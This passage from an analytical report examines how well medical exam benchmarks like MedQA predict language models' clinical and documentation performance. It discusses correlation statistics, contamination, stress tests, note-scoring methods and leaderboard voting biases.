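The individual rows are uncertain, however, because each task had only 3.6 models on average. With three untied models, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. If the exam and clinical orders were unrelated, the average ρ over 13 such tasks would typically be about 0.2 away from zero, so the 0.28 for extraction is weak evidence of a link. Five treatment tasks are also too few to show that MedQA predicts performance on treatment better than on diagnosis. The drop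 from diagnosis to extraction is larger and more likely to be real.

### What pushes the figure up, and what pushes it down

Kim and Yoon describe the outcomes as real-world clinical performance, but 66% of the results came from multiple-choice questions. This probably raises the correlation, because a model that is good at choosing among options on MedQA will also be good at it on other multiple-choice tasks. The effect looks small, since the average ρ was 0.60 for the 69 multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for the 25 tasks in which experts rated the answers.

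Where the questions came from matters more. Of the 94 tasks, 19 came from board examinations and 20 from quizzes, so for these, MedQA scores were mostly predicting scores on other exams. The average ρ for the other three sources, weighted by number of tasks, is about 0.50 instead of 0.59. Even those 55 tasks are largely written cases and common questions, not work on a patient's chart.

The mix of models probably raises the figure too. GPT models supplied 51.7% of the results, and nearly any benchmark would rank GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 is better at almost everything. Ranking rival products of the same generation, as a hospital choosing between them must do, is harder.

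Other flaws also lower the figure. Many papers did not specify which version of a commercial model was tested. For journal papers, Kim and Yoon assumed it was the newest one available three months before the journal received the manuscript. Wherever that was wrong, they matched a clinical result with another version's exam score, which weakens the apparent relationship. Small test sets have the same effect.

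Kim and Yoon also combined all the studies in a statistical model to estimate one overall clinical score for each language model, and the results show how noisy the clinical data are. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranked highest, often above the average for doctors, which is plausible for that period. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ranked above Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Kim and Yoon advise caution about the Llama estimate because few comparisons connect that model to the others.

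Short lists of models also lower ρ on average. If exam scores and clinical scores both follow bell curves and ρ is 0.70 across a long list of models, the average ρ would be about 0.56 in random groups of three and about 0.59 in groups of four. Kim and Yoon's 0.59 is therefore roughly what groups of their size would produce if ρ across a long list were 0.7, so exam scores may track clinical performance more closely than their result indicates. This bias is another reason to prefer τ, which doesn't have it.

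These errors partly cancel, but their exact net effect is unknown. For the models of 2023 and 2024, MedQA seems to have ordered about three in four pairs of models correctly on exam-like and case-based tasks, and fewer on extraction. The search ended too early to include many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the rankings. Their absence limits how well 0.59 applies to a purchase today, but doesn't make it wrong for the older models.

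### Why the correlation shrinks at the top

The correlation between exam scores and clinical performance depends on how much the models differ in ability. If they range from nearly useless to excellent, almost any two sensible tests will rank them similarly. If a buyer removes the weak models, the remaining exam scores lie close together, and whatever the exam doesn't measure has more influence on how the models rank on clinical tasks, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

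The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose clinical performance is a straight-line function of the exam score plus scatter that has nothing to do with the exam. If the total variance of clinical performance is 1, the exam accounts for ρ² of it and the scatter for 1 − ρ². Now keep only models whose exam scores have a standard deviation u times the original. The part due to the exam shrinks to ρ²u², and the scatter stays the same. The new squared correlation is the exam's share of the new total, ρ²u² / (1 − ρ² + ρ²u²), and its square root is

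ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ = 0.59 and u = 0.3, ρ′ is 0.177 / 0.827, or about 0.21. The table gives ρ′ for other values of u, with a second column that starts from a correlation of 0.70 in case short lists made the measured correlation too low. The spreads in points assume a standard deviation of 20, taken from Kim and Yoon's medical scores.

| Standard deviation of exam scores | u | ρ′ if ρ = 0.59 | ρ′ if ρ = 0.70 |
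|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 6 points | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 2 points | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 points | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the formula applies to linear correlation and 0.59 is an average of rank correlations. The models within a single study were also probably less varied than the whole collection. And the relationship can't stay linear near 100%, where a model may keep improving at clinical work while its exam score has little room to rise. Still, the starting value makes little difference once the spread is small. Whether MedQA's correlation across all models is 0.59 or 0.70, it is almost no help in predicting which of two models will do better clinically when their exam scores are two points apart.

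How much this matters to a buyer depends on how much the leading models differ on the real task. The formula assumes that they differ as much as weaker models do in the abilities that the exam misses. If so, a buyer who follows the exam is choosing almost at random. When four models' scores on the real task have a standard deviation of 5 points, a random choice is on average about 5 points worse than the best of the four. If the models have also converged on the real task, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average gap is about 1 point and the buyer could choose on price.

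A 2026 comparison shows that leading models can be close on an exam and further apart on another test. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini had the highest MedQA score, 97.4%, in the *Nature Medicine* paper that OpenEvidence criticized. In open-ended health conversations, OpenAI's GPT led with 88.0%, followed by Gemini with 79.3% and Anthropic's Claude with 77.0%. Choosing a model for such conversations by MedQA score would therefore have meant choosing Gemini, which scored 8.7 points below GPT. The second test is also a benchmark, so this gap does not measure the difference on real work, but it does show that MedQA scores are close together at least partly because of the exam's ceiling.

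### Margins of error and a perfect score

Chance adds to the problem. A test score is an estimate of how often a model would be right on all questions of that kind, and the estimate varies with the questions that happen to be in the test. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 96% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions has a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points either way, so two models that score 95.5% and 96.5% have overlapping ranges. Comparing the models question by question can be somewhat more precise, because both answer the same questions and only those that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. But this requires each model's result on every question, and leaderboards usually publish only totals.

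In September 2026, Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that Darwin, a model from the American company OpenEvidence, had reached the maximum score of 100% on MedQA. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The set had about half as many questions as the standard MedQA test, so these percentages are not strictly comparable with older ones.

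The three rivals' scores correspond to two, five and six wrong answers. If two equally good models differed on only two questions, there would be a 50% chance that the same model got both right, so Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5 is no evidence that it is the better model. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attribute to chance, but is only six questions out of 660. Darwin may also make occasional errors despite its perfect score, because a model with a true error rate of 0.45% would answer all 660 questions correctly about one time in twenty. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which corresponds to the last row of the table above.

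A harder exam can spread the models' scores out again. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a more difficult set of medical questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. But MedQA's correlation with clinical work may not hold for MedXpertQA. Kim and Yoon wanted to include MedXpertQA and other recent tests but could not find enough published results. A question may be hard because it concerns a rare disease, and skill with rare diseases may have little to do with how well a model writes a routine letter.

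According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence warned against reading too much into its result because the benchmarks test a model working alone. Doctors use such tools as an aid, the company said, so an answer is good if it helps a physician decide better. Hospitals also could not simply buy the winning model, Darwin, because it was a research preview, open by application to institutional partners and researchers.

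### Five models on Kenyan cases

Doctors who grade free-text answers might be able to separate the best models if exams no longer can. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tried this in Kenya in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Nurses in three counties wrote thousands of cases from their own practice, and the researchers drew a random sample of 507, covering 12 areas such as child health, surgery and mental health. Five models answered them in July and August 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and DeepSeek's R1. Kenyan doctors, more than half of them in their first year of practice, answered the same cases.

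Six experienced family physicians scored the answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them, on eleven five-point scales, including agreement with guidelines, missing information, and the likelihood and extent of harm. The models clearly beat the doctors on most scales. The comparison was not quite fair, because the doctors wrote about 100 words, as they would to a colleague, while the models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and wrote several times as much.

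The comparison among the five models matters more for a buyer, and on most scales the researchers could not reliably tell them apart. Each had a better than 90% chance of scoring at least 4 out of 5, and their credible intervals (the ranges likely to contain the true values) overlapped. o3 had the highest average on nearly every scale. MedGemma, which is small enough to run on modest local hardware, was in the same group as much larger commercial models.

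The models may still have differed in quality, for two reasons. First, the raters often disagreed, and inconsistent ratings can hide real differences. Their agreement on the models' answers, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.40, depending on the scale and the model. Second, there was probably a real gap between the best and worst models, even though their intervals overlap. For leaving out critical information, the best model averaged 4.68 and the worst 4.16. With 507 answers per model, chance alone would rarely move an average by more than about 0.1. The order of the models in between may still be uncertain.

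The ratings also did not reflect a large difference in answer length. The median answer was 377 words from DeepSeek-R1 and 1,015 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet all the models scored between 4.25 and 4.35 for avoiding irrelevant content. Expert ratings can therefore have a ceiling too. Mwaniki and colleagues did not compare their results with exam scores, so the study adds no new correlation. It suggests that, on written cases like these, choosing the wrong one of five good models might lower the rating by half a point out of five, or make no detectable difference.

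### Leaked questions

The exam scores above may be inflated. MedQA's questions have been public since 2020, and developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include those questions. OpenEvidence raised this objection in the dispute that Kucharski describes, but it applies equally to the perfect score that the company advertised for Darwin.

Leaked test questions distort a ranking most when the models are close. Suppose one model would answer 94% of unseen questions correctly and another 95%, but the first has memorized a quarter of the test. The first model would then score 0.75 × 94 + 25 = 95.5% and move ahead. If the true levels were 50% and 70%, the same leak would raise the weaker model only to 62.5%, and the order would not change. Leaks are therefore a bigger threat to the top of a ranking today than they were to rankings in 2023, when models were far apart.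 If every model has memorized the same questions, the order stays the same but the gaps shrink.

### Altered questions

Outsiders rarely know what a model has seen in training, so researchers alter the test and see how the score changes. Gu and colleagues did this in stress tests using medical image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question gives a short case, one or more pictures, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, and several possible answers. The researchers first removed the pictures.

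| Model | NEJM score with images | NEJM score without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% |

Many of these questions can be answered from the text, so a high score without the picture is not a fault in itself. But the ranking also stays almost the same without the pictures. Of the 14 pairs of models with different scores, 13 keep their order, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini change places. A hospital that wanted a model to interpret images would therefore learn little about that ability from a leaderboard built on this quiz.

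Gu and colleagues then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. Without it, GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want, but the scoring rule penalised this, so it scored 3.4%.

To find out where the extra points came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of guessing. The original options must therefore have contained clues. GPT-5 might have remembered that set of options from its training, or worked out which answer best fitted a typical question with those alternatives. The test shows that GPT-5 used a shortcut, but not whether it had seen the questions in training.

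Gu and colleagues have weaker evidence than their summary implies for the warning that models change their answers after trivial alterations, such as reordering the options. When the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the picture and eight more with it. Changes this small could be mostly chance, and these results don't suggest that reordering hurts a model that has all the information it needs.

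Swapping the image had a much larger effect. For 40 questions, the researchers substituted an image that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but drops of more than 30 points suggest that part of the original score came from links between familiar questions and familiar answers. In a hospital, a model that relies on such links could misjudge a patient who differs from a textbook case in only one respect.

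Other researchers vary the test while it runs. MCML (2026), a machine learning research centre in Munich, describes a July 2026 study in *Nature Health* that uses dynamic red-teaming, an adaptive search for a model's failures, to find weaknesses that a fixed benchmark can miss. A changing test is also much harder to memorize.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Stress tests of medical image reasoning appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, and Topol (2026), an American cardiologist, announced them and said the models were not ready. He named GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2024 and 2025. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones even on the altered questions, so the models now on sale may be less fragile. A buyer can't tell this from their exam scores, because a model gets the same score on the original questions whether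 it reached the answers by reasoning or by shortcuts.

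## Whether exam skill carries over to writing notes and summaries

The studies Kim and Yoon pooled have no separate category for note writing. The closest is information extraction, where MedQA scores predicted performance little better than chance. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the hospital's question in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They ranked 71 models on exam questions and compared the order with outside rankings, two of them for clinical documentation. The exam order agreed with users' medical votes on about 78% of model pairs, with a ranking for visit notes on 67%, and with a ranking for summaries on only 35%. But the two documentation figures rest on just 14 models, and other results from 2026 put the share of matching pairs between 58% and 76%.

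### An exam for 71 models

Luo and colleagues drew 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the harder MedXpertQA, 100 on each of 11 topics from the US medical licensing exam outline. They picked 100 models at random from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection, and kept the 71 that answered reliably and within two minutes. They instructed each model to reply with only a single letter. Accuracy ranged from 14.8% for a small programming model to 74.5% for GPT-5. All the models were released in August 2025 or earlier.

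Plain accuracy counts every question equally. Luo and colleagues' own method, MedIRT, instead uses item response theory, which testing bodies use to allow for differences between questions. It describes each question by two numbers: its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If θ is a model's ability on the topic, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

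The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry formula for votes, with the question in place of the opposing model. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose two models have abilities (θ) of 1 and 0, and a question has a difficulty (b) of 0.5. If a is 2, the stronger model has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the weaker one 27%. If a is 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%, so their answers are much weaker evidence of which model is better. A computer searches for the values of a, b and θ that best fit all the recorded answers.

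The method assumes that all the questions on a topic measure one ability. To check this, Luo and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a common pattern in the right and wrong answers, and dropped the questions that hardly followed it. That left 645 of the 1,100 questions, including only 31 on communication. Using these, they correctly predicted 83.3% of new models' answers to questions they had held back, compared with 81.2% when they used all 1,100. Part of the gain may come from no longer having to predict answers to the dropped questions.

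The refinement changes little for a buyer. It raises the exam's agreement with medical votes from 78% to 80% of pairs and lowers its agreement with the visit-note ranking from 67% to 66%. No difference between the two methods was statistically significant. The correlations below therefore use plain accuracy, which most leaderboards publish.

### Agreement with the outside rankings

Luo and colleagues compared each outside ranking with their own by calculating Kendall's τ on the models that appeared in both. The table also gives the share of model pairs that were in the same order in both rankings, which is approximate because some models tied. The p-value is the probability of a τ at least that far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated.

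| Outside ranking | Models in common | τ | Pairs in the same order | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, votes on medical prompts | 36 | 0.57 | 78% | below 0.01 |
| Arena, experts' votes on medical prompts | 21 | 0.44 | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedHELM, all tasks | 6 | 0.73 | 87% | 0.05 |
| MedHELM, administration and workflow | 6 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.13 |
| HealthBench conversations | 8 | 0.55 | 77% | 0.06 |
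| Refusing harmful medical requests | 14 | 0.51 | 75% | 0.01 |
| Open-ended health questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% | 0.04 |
| Visit notes (ACI-Bench) | 14 | 0.34 | 67% | 0.10 |
| Summaries | 14 | −0.30 | 35% | 0.16 |

The highest figure, for MedHELM, is based on only 15 pairs of models, 13 of which were in the same order. Stanford AIMS Lab lists MedQA questions as part of MedHELM, and this overlap may explain some of the agreement.

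Neither documentation result is statistically significant. If two orders of n models are unrelated, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

If there were no true relationship, Kendall's τ for 14 models would have a standard deviation of 0.20, so 0.34 and −0.30 are 1.7 and 1.5 standard deviations from zero. The true relationship between exam rank and summarizing could be clearly negative, absent or slightly positive. It would take about 23 models for a τ of −0.30 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

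Luo and colleagues interpret the weak results as support for the exam. They describe summarizing notes as a skill unrelated to medical knowledge, so a good test of medical reasoning should not predict it. This plausibly explains a τ near zero, but it makes the exam hard to fault, because a high correlation with an outside ranking also counts as evidence for it. It would not explain a truly negative τ, which would require models that know more medicine to write worse summaries, or the scoring to penalize something they do. But summarizing notes does require medical knowledge, since part of the task is to list a patient's diagnoses.

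### How MEDIC scores notes and summaries

Both documentation rankings come from MEDIC, a test suite built mainly at M42, an Abu Dhabi health company that also develops medical models. Its tasks include exam questions, medical calculations, database queries, spotting errors in notes, and several kinds of writing (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, *MEDIC*, 2026).

For visit notes, MEDIC uses ACI-Bench, a set of doctor-patient conversations that Yim and colleagues published in 2023 and that expert medical scribes have checked. The model turns each conversation into a note under six headings, from the chief complaint to the assessment and plan, which is close to what a hospital would want it to do.

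The summarizing task is less like hospital work. In one part, the model condenses clinical trial protocols of 3,000 to 8,000 tokens. In the other, it reads a progress note, a doctor's running record of a patient in hospital, and lists three to seven problems or diagnoses. Neither part requires an account of a whole stay. MEDIC does have a discharge task, in which the model reads the rest of a discharge summary and writes the missing account of the stay and instructions for the patient. But Kanithi and colleagues score it by word overlap with the original, and Luo and colleagues did not compare its results with exam results.

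To score notes and summaries without a reference text, Kanithi and colleagues use a method they call cross-examination. A model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the source and writes questions to which the source's answer is yes. It does the same for the model's output. Then it answers the source's questions from the output alone, and the output's questions from the source alone, choosing between yes, no and "I don't know". This produces four scores:

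- Coverage is the share of the source's questions that the judge can answer from the output.
- Conformity is the share of the source's questions on which the output does not contradict the source.
- Consistency is the share of the output's questions that the judge can answer from the source, so it falls when the model adds facts.
- Conciseness, which counts only for summaries, is the percentage by which the output is shorter than the source.

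In one example, a woman with a rare metabolic disorder describes her seizures and the births of her three children. The model's note recommends genetic counselling, but the judge found no mention of it in the conversation. The note scored 90 for coverage, 100 for conformity and 80 for consistency.

The overall score for summaries depends heavily on how it combines these parts. Kanithi and colleagues define it as the average of coverage, conformity, consistency, and the harmonic mean of coverage and conciseness (an average that stays low if either is low). M42's public leaderboard gives the same definition, but its totals match the average of only the last three terms. The top model scores 64.31 for coverage, 95.78 for conformity, 99.61 for consistency and 72.32 for conciseness, so its harmonic mean is 68.08. Averaging all four terms in the definition gives 81.94, while leaving out the separate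 coverage term gives the published total of 87.82.

With the four-number formula, the model now in seventh place, whose coverage of 79.89 is much higher than the leader's, would be first. Most of the published totals lie between about 82 and 88, so small changes in scoring can move a model many places. A τ calculated from this ranking therefore reflects both the formula and the quality of the summaries.

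### Exam order and summary order in MEDIC's own results

Kanithi and colleagues' 2026 paper on MEDIC provides a second test, because only four of its 14 models are among the 71 that Luo and colleagues ranked. It lists scores for 11 of the 14 on MedQA, summarizing and MedCalc, a set of medical calculations from patients' notes.

| Model | MedQA | Summaries | MedCalc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85 | 83.8 | 51.6 |
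| Mistral Large 3 | 84 | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83 | 83.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 82.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82 | 86.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 78 | 84.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 87.4 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 79.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64 | 82.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64 | 83.7 | 34.8 |
| Med42 8B | 63 | 81.3 | 15.0 |

MedQA and summary scores put 30 of the 52 untied pairs of models (58%) in the same order, a weak positive correlation (τ of about 0.15). Qwen2.5 72B writes the best summaries despite a middling exam score, while Mistral Large 3 ranks second on the exam but ninth of these 11 models on summaries. A hospital that chose a model for its MedQA score would have had a selection loss on summaries of 3.6 points with Kimi K2 Thinking or 5.7 with Mistral Large 3.

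Exam rank is a much better guide to calculation, where it matches the order of 43 of the 52 pairs of models (83%). It matches 65% of pairs for writing database queries. For saying whether a clinical note contains an error, it matches 47% of pairs among the ten models with both scores, which is no better than chance. Kanithi and colleagues conclude that exam knowledge does not reliably predict success at practical tasks such as calculation. Models do score much lower on calculation and database queries, with medians below 40% compared with above 75% on the exams, but those that rank higher on the exams usually rank higher on calculation too.

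The 58% for summaries is fragile because it comes from so few models that even the sign of the correlation can depend on how the researchers gave the exam. Kanithi and colleagues had the models answer MedQA without writing anything, by comparing the probabilities they gave to the options, which puts a model that normally reasons before answering at a disadvantage. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 70% this way, 13 points below DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. When Luo and colleagues allowed a little reasoning, it ranked fourth of 71, above both. If it moved to the top of MEDIC's exam column, the share of pairs in the same order would fall from 58% to 44%, and τ from 0.15 to −0.11.

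### Visit notes by newer models

*MedScribe* (2026) is a more recent ranking by Vals AI, an American company that tests language models. Each model receives the transcript of a visit and writes a SOAP note, which has standard subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections. Privacy rules make real recordings hard to use, so Vals AI generated its transcripts from real notes without patients' names. Medical scribes and a physician assistant could not tell these transcripts from real ones. They also wrote a checklist for each of the 100 notes, and a language model judges the notes against these checklists. After adjustments to its instructions, the judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 80.5% of 180 checks.

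On 29 October 2026 the visit-note ranking covered 109 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 91.4%. In April a separate exam ranking, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), had OpenAI's GPT 5.1 second with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview third with 96.37%. On visit notes, GPT 5.1 scored 88.1% and ranked 14th, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 76.1% and ranked 77th. Their exam scores would not have helped a hospital predict this 12-point difference. The exam's leader, o1, is not in the note ranking, and Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because the exam is saturated.

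Comparing two top models isn't enough to tell whether exam scores predict note-writing scores across a wider range of models. Seven models that Luo and colleagues tested also have Vals AI scores for visit notes, so we can compare their exam and note scores.

| Model | Exam accuracy (Luo and colleagues) | Visit notes (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 73.6% |
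| GPT-5 Nano | 61.2% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.0% | 72.8% |

The two rankings agree on 16 of 21 pairs, or 76%, which gives a τ of 0.52 and a ρ of 0.64. This agreement is closer than Luo and colleagues found for visit notes, and similar to Kim and Yoon's overall figure for MedQA. But two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce a τ at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The two teams also may not have run the models with the same settings. A buyer choosing by exam score would have picked GPT-5, which also ranked first for writing notes. If GPT-5 was too expensive, the buyer would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored more than nine points lower on notes than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

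Newer or larger models don't always write better notes either. GPT 5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77.6%, about ten points below the older GPT 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, scored 85.2%. Differences in length, rather than accuracy, may explain some of these reversals. Vals AI notes that longer outputs tend to score higher, and that GPT 5.1 writes much longer notes than most models. On MEDIC's summaries, by contrast, longer text loses points for conciseness. Writing at greater length could therefore raise a model's place in one documentation ranking and lower it in the other, without any change in its medical knowledge or factual accuracy.

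Larger comparisons are scarce, partly because researchers save money by giving open-ended tasks to fewer models. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* tested 46 models on questions with checkable answers, mostly exam questions, but only some of the best on open-ended tasks. A model that is mediocre at exams but good at writing would be left out of the open-ended tasks.

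### Why the two skills can part

Writing a good note takes abilities that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure, including the ability to make the note thorough, organized and useful. Notes by AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, were especially weak in these three areas, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

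The two tasks also use medical knowledge differently. The answer to an exam question is not in the text, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. In a note, every fact about the patient has to come from the source. Medical knowledge still helps the model recognize a drug name or see which symptom matters, which may be why exam rank has some relationship with note quality. But the same knowledge can lead a model to add things that are not in the source.

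Suppose a 62-year-old man tells his doctor that his ankles have been swollen for a month and that he gets breathless on the stairs. The doctor asks about chest pain, and he says he has had none. After listening to his chest, the doctor says, "Your lungs sound clear," and orders a blood test and an ultrasound of the heart. One model writes this note: "Ankle swelling for one month, breathless on stairs, no chest pain. Lungs clear. Plan: blood test and echocardiogram." A second model writes the same note but adds "neck veins distended" after "lungs clear".

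The addition is medically plausible, because swollen ankles, breathlessness and distended neck veins often occur together in heart failure. If an exam asked what other sign to expect in this man, "distended neck veins" could well be the correct answer. But in the note, it is a false examination finding. A cardiologist who relied on it might think heart failure more likely than the doctor's findings suggest. The doctor might also miss the error when signing the draft, because it fits the rest of the case.

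MEDIC's scoring could detect this error but would barely lower the note's score. Suppose the judge writes ten questions from the second note and one of them is about the neck veins. The transcript doesn't answer that question, so consistency falls to 90. With full marks for coverage and conformity, the note scores (100 + 100 + 90)/3, or 96.7. The best average on either of M42's two note-writing rankings is 96.1, so a model could lead both while inventing one finding in every note.

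It is unclear whether models with more medical knowledge invent more. GPT-OSS-120B fits that pattern, but one model can't establish a general rule. Kanithi and colleagues ranked it first for open-ended health questions, yet found that it had the lowest consistency among the ten models with the best cross-examination scores. An explanation that is correct and welcome in an answer counts as an unsupported addition in a summary.

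A note writer also has to decide what to leave out. In a sample transcript from Vals AI, a school student with a sore throat talks about a brother's recent infection, a worried grandmother, missed classes, a 23-pound weight gain and a long list of medicines. The note should include the fact that the student stopped one of these medicines in September and has not been taking another, but it can omit the grandmother's relief at the test results. An exam question may also contain distracting details, but the model never has to decide which ones the next reader needs.

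The same student takes both sertraline and escitalopram, two similar antidepressants that doctors seldom prescribe together. A model with good drug knowledge might omit one because it looks like a mistake. An accurate note lists both, because the student confirmed taking them, and lets the doctor decide whether the combination is right.

Format can matter as much as content. In MEDIC's error-spotting task, the model has to reply "CORRECT" or give the number of the wrong sentence followed by a corrected version. Microsoft's Phi-4 was right about whether a note contained an error only 3% of the time. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain a score so far below that of a coin toss, so the model probably failed to follow the reply format. A hospital that feeds a model's output straight into its record system would have the same problem if the model ignored the template.

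Finally, Kanithi and colleagues could not run several models on the longest tasks, either because the documents exceeded the models' context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or because the models needed too much room for their reasoning. Exam questions are short, so this limit does not affect exam scores. A hospital can rule out some of these models by comparing their published context window sizes with the length of its own records.

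## What users' and clinicians' votes measure

Votes can reflect qualities that cannot be scored with an exam's answer key. But votes from the public on Arena and from clinicians on MedArena mainly show which model people prefer for answering questions. They are much weaker evidence of which model would summarize a patient's chart faithfully.

### Who votes on Arena, and on which prompts

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. Reiter (2025) describes Arena's voters as "random people", and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as a community of model enthusiasts, so they do not seem to be drawn specifically from hospital staff.

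Most prompts have nothing to do with medicine. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, about 28% concern software, 25% writing and language, and 17% the sciences. Medicine and healthcare is a smaller category with its own ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns prompts to these fields, and a DeepSeek model separately tags about 5.5% of all prompts as "expert". Both models read only the prompt and know nothing about the person who typed it. A parent's vote on a question about a child's rash therefore counts as much in the medical ranking as a paediatrician's. (The "expert" medical votes that Luo and colleagues compared with exam scores are probably votes on expert-tagged prompts too.)

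Clinicians ask harder questions, and harder questions separate models better. Scale Labs rated 61.2% of the prompts medical professionals wrote in their own field as highly difficult. When LMArena compared equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned 84 rating points on expert prompts and 56 on all prompts. At those gaps, the first model would beat the thirtieth 62% of the time on expert prompts and 58% of the time on all prompts.

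A model can also do well in one category and poorly in another. When LMArena introduced these categories in late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highly in medicine and healthcare but fell sharply on expert prompts. A hospital could have drawn opposite conclusions about GPT-4o from the two lists, and neither list was based on votes from verified doctors.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two models in March 2026 and has counted these votes since 12 May. The new contests include earlier conversation and tend to have longer, harder prompts, so they are a little closer to clinical work. The votes also showed a bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases, but they show that a vote can depend on things unrelated to the quality of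 the answer.

### Publishing the best of many scores

A company can use Arena to decide which version of a model to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could withhold its weaker results.

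The highest score among several variants tends to overstate that variant's true rating, even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating includes some error because the number of votes is limited, and the highest rating usually has an error in its favor. If the variants are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds their shared true rating by an average of 1.5σ with 10 variants, 2.0σ with 27 and 2.2σ with 50.

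Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, to Arena twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of this noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that the critics had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. By the calculation above, that estimate implies a σ of about 5 points. The two Aya copies had margins of error of about 20 points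 either way, which corresponds to a σ of about 10. With that σ, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 20 points.

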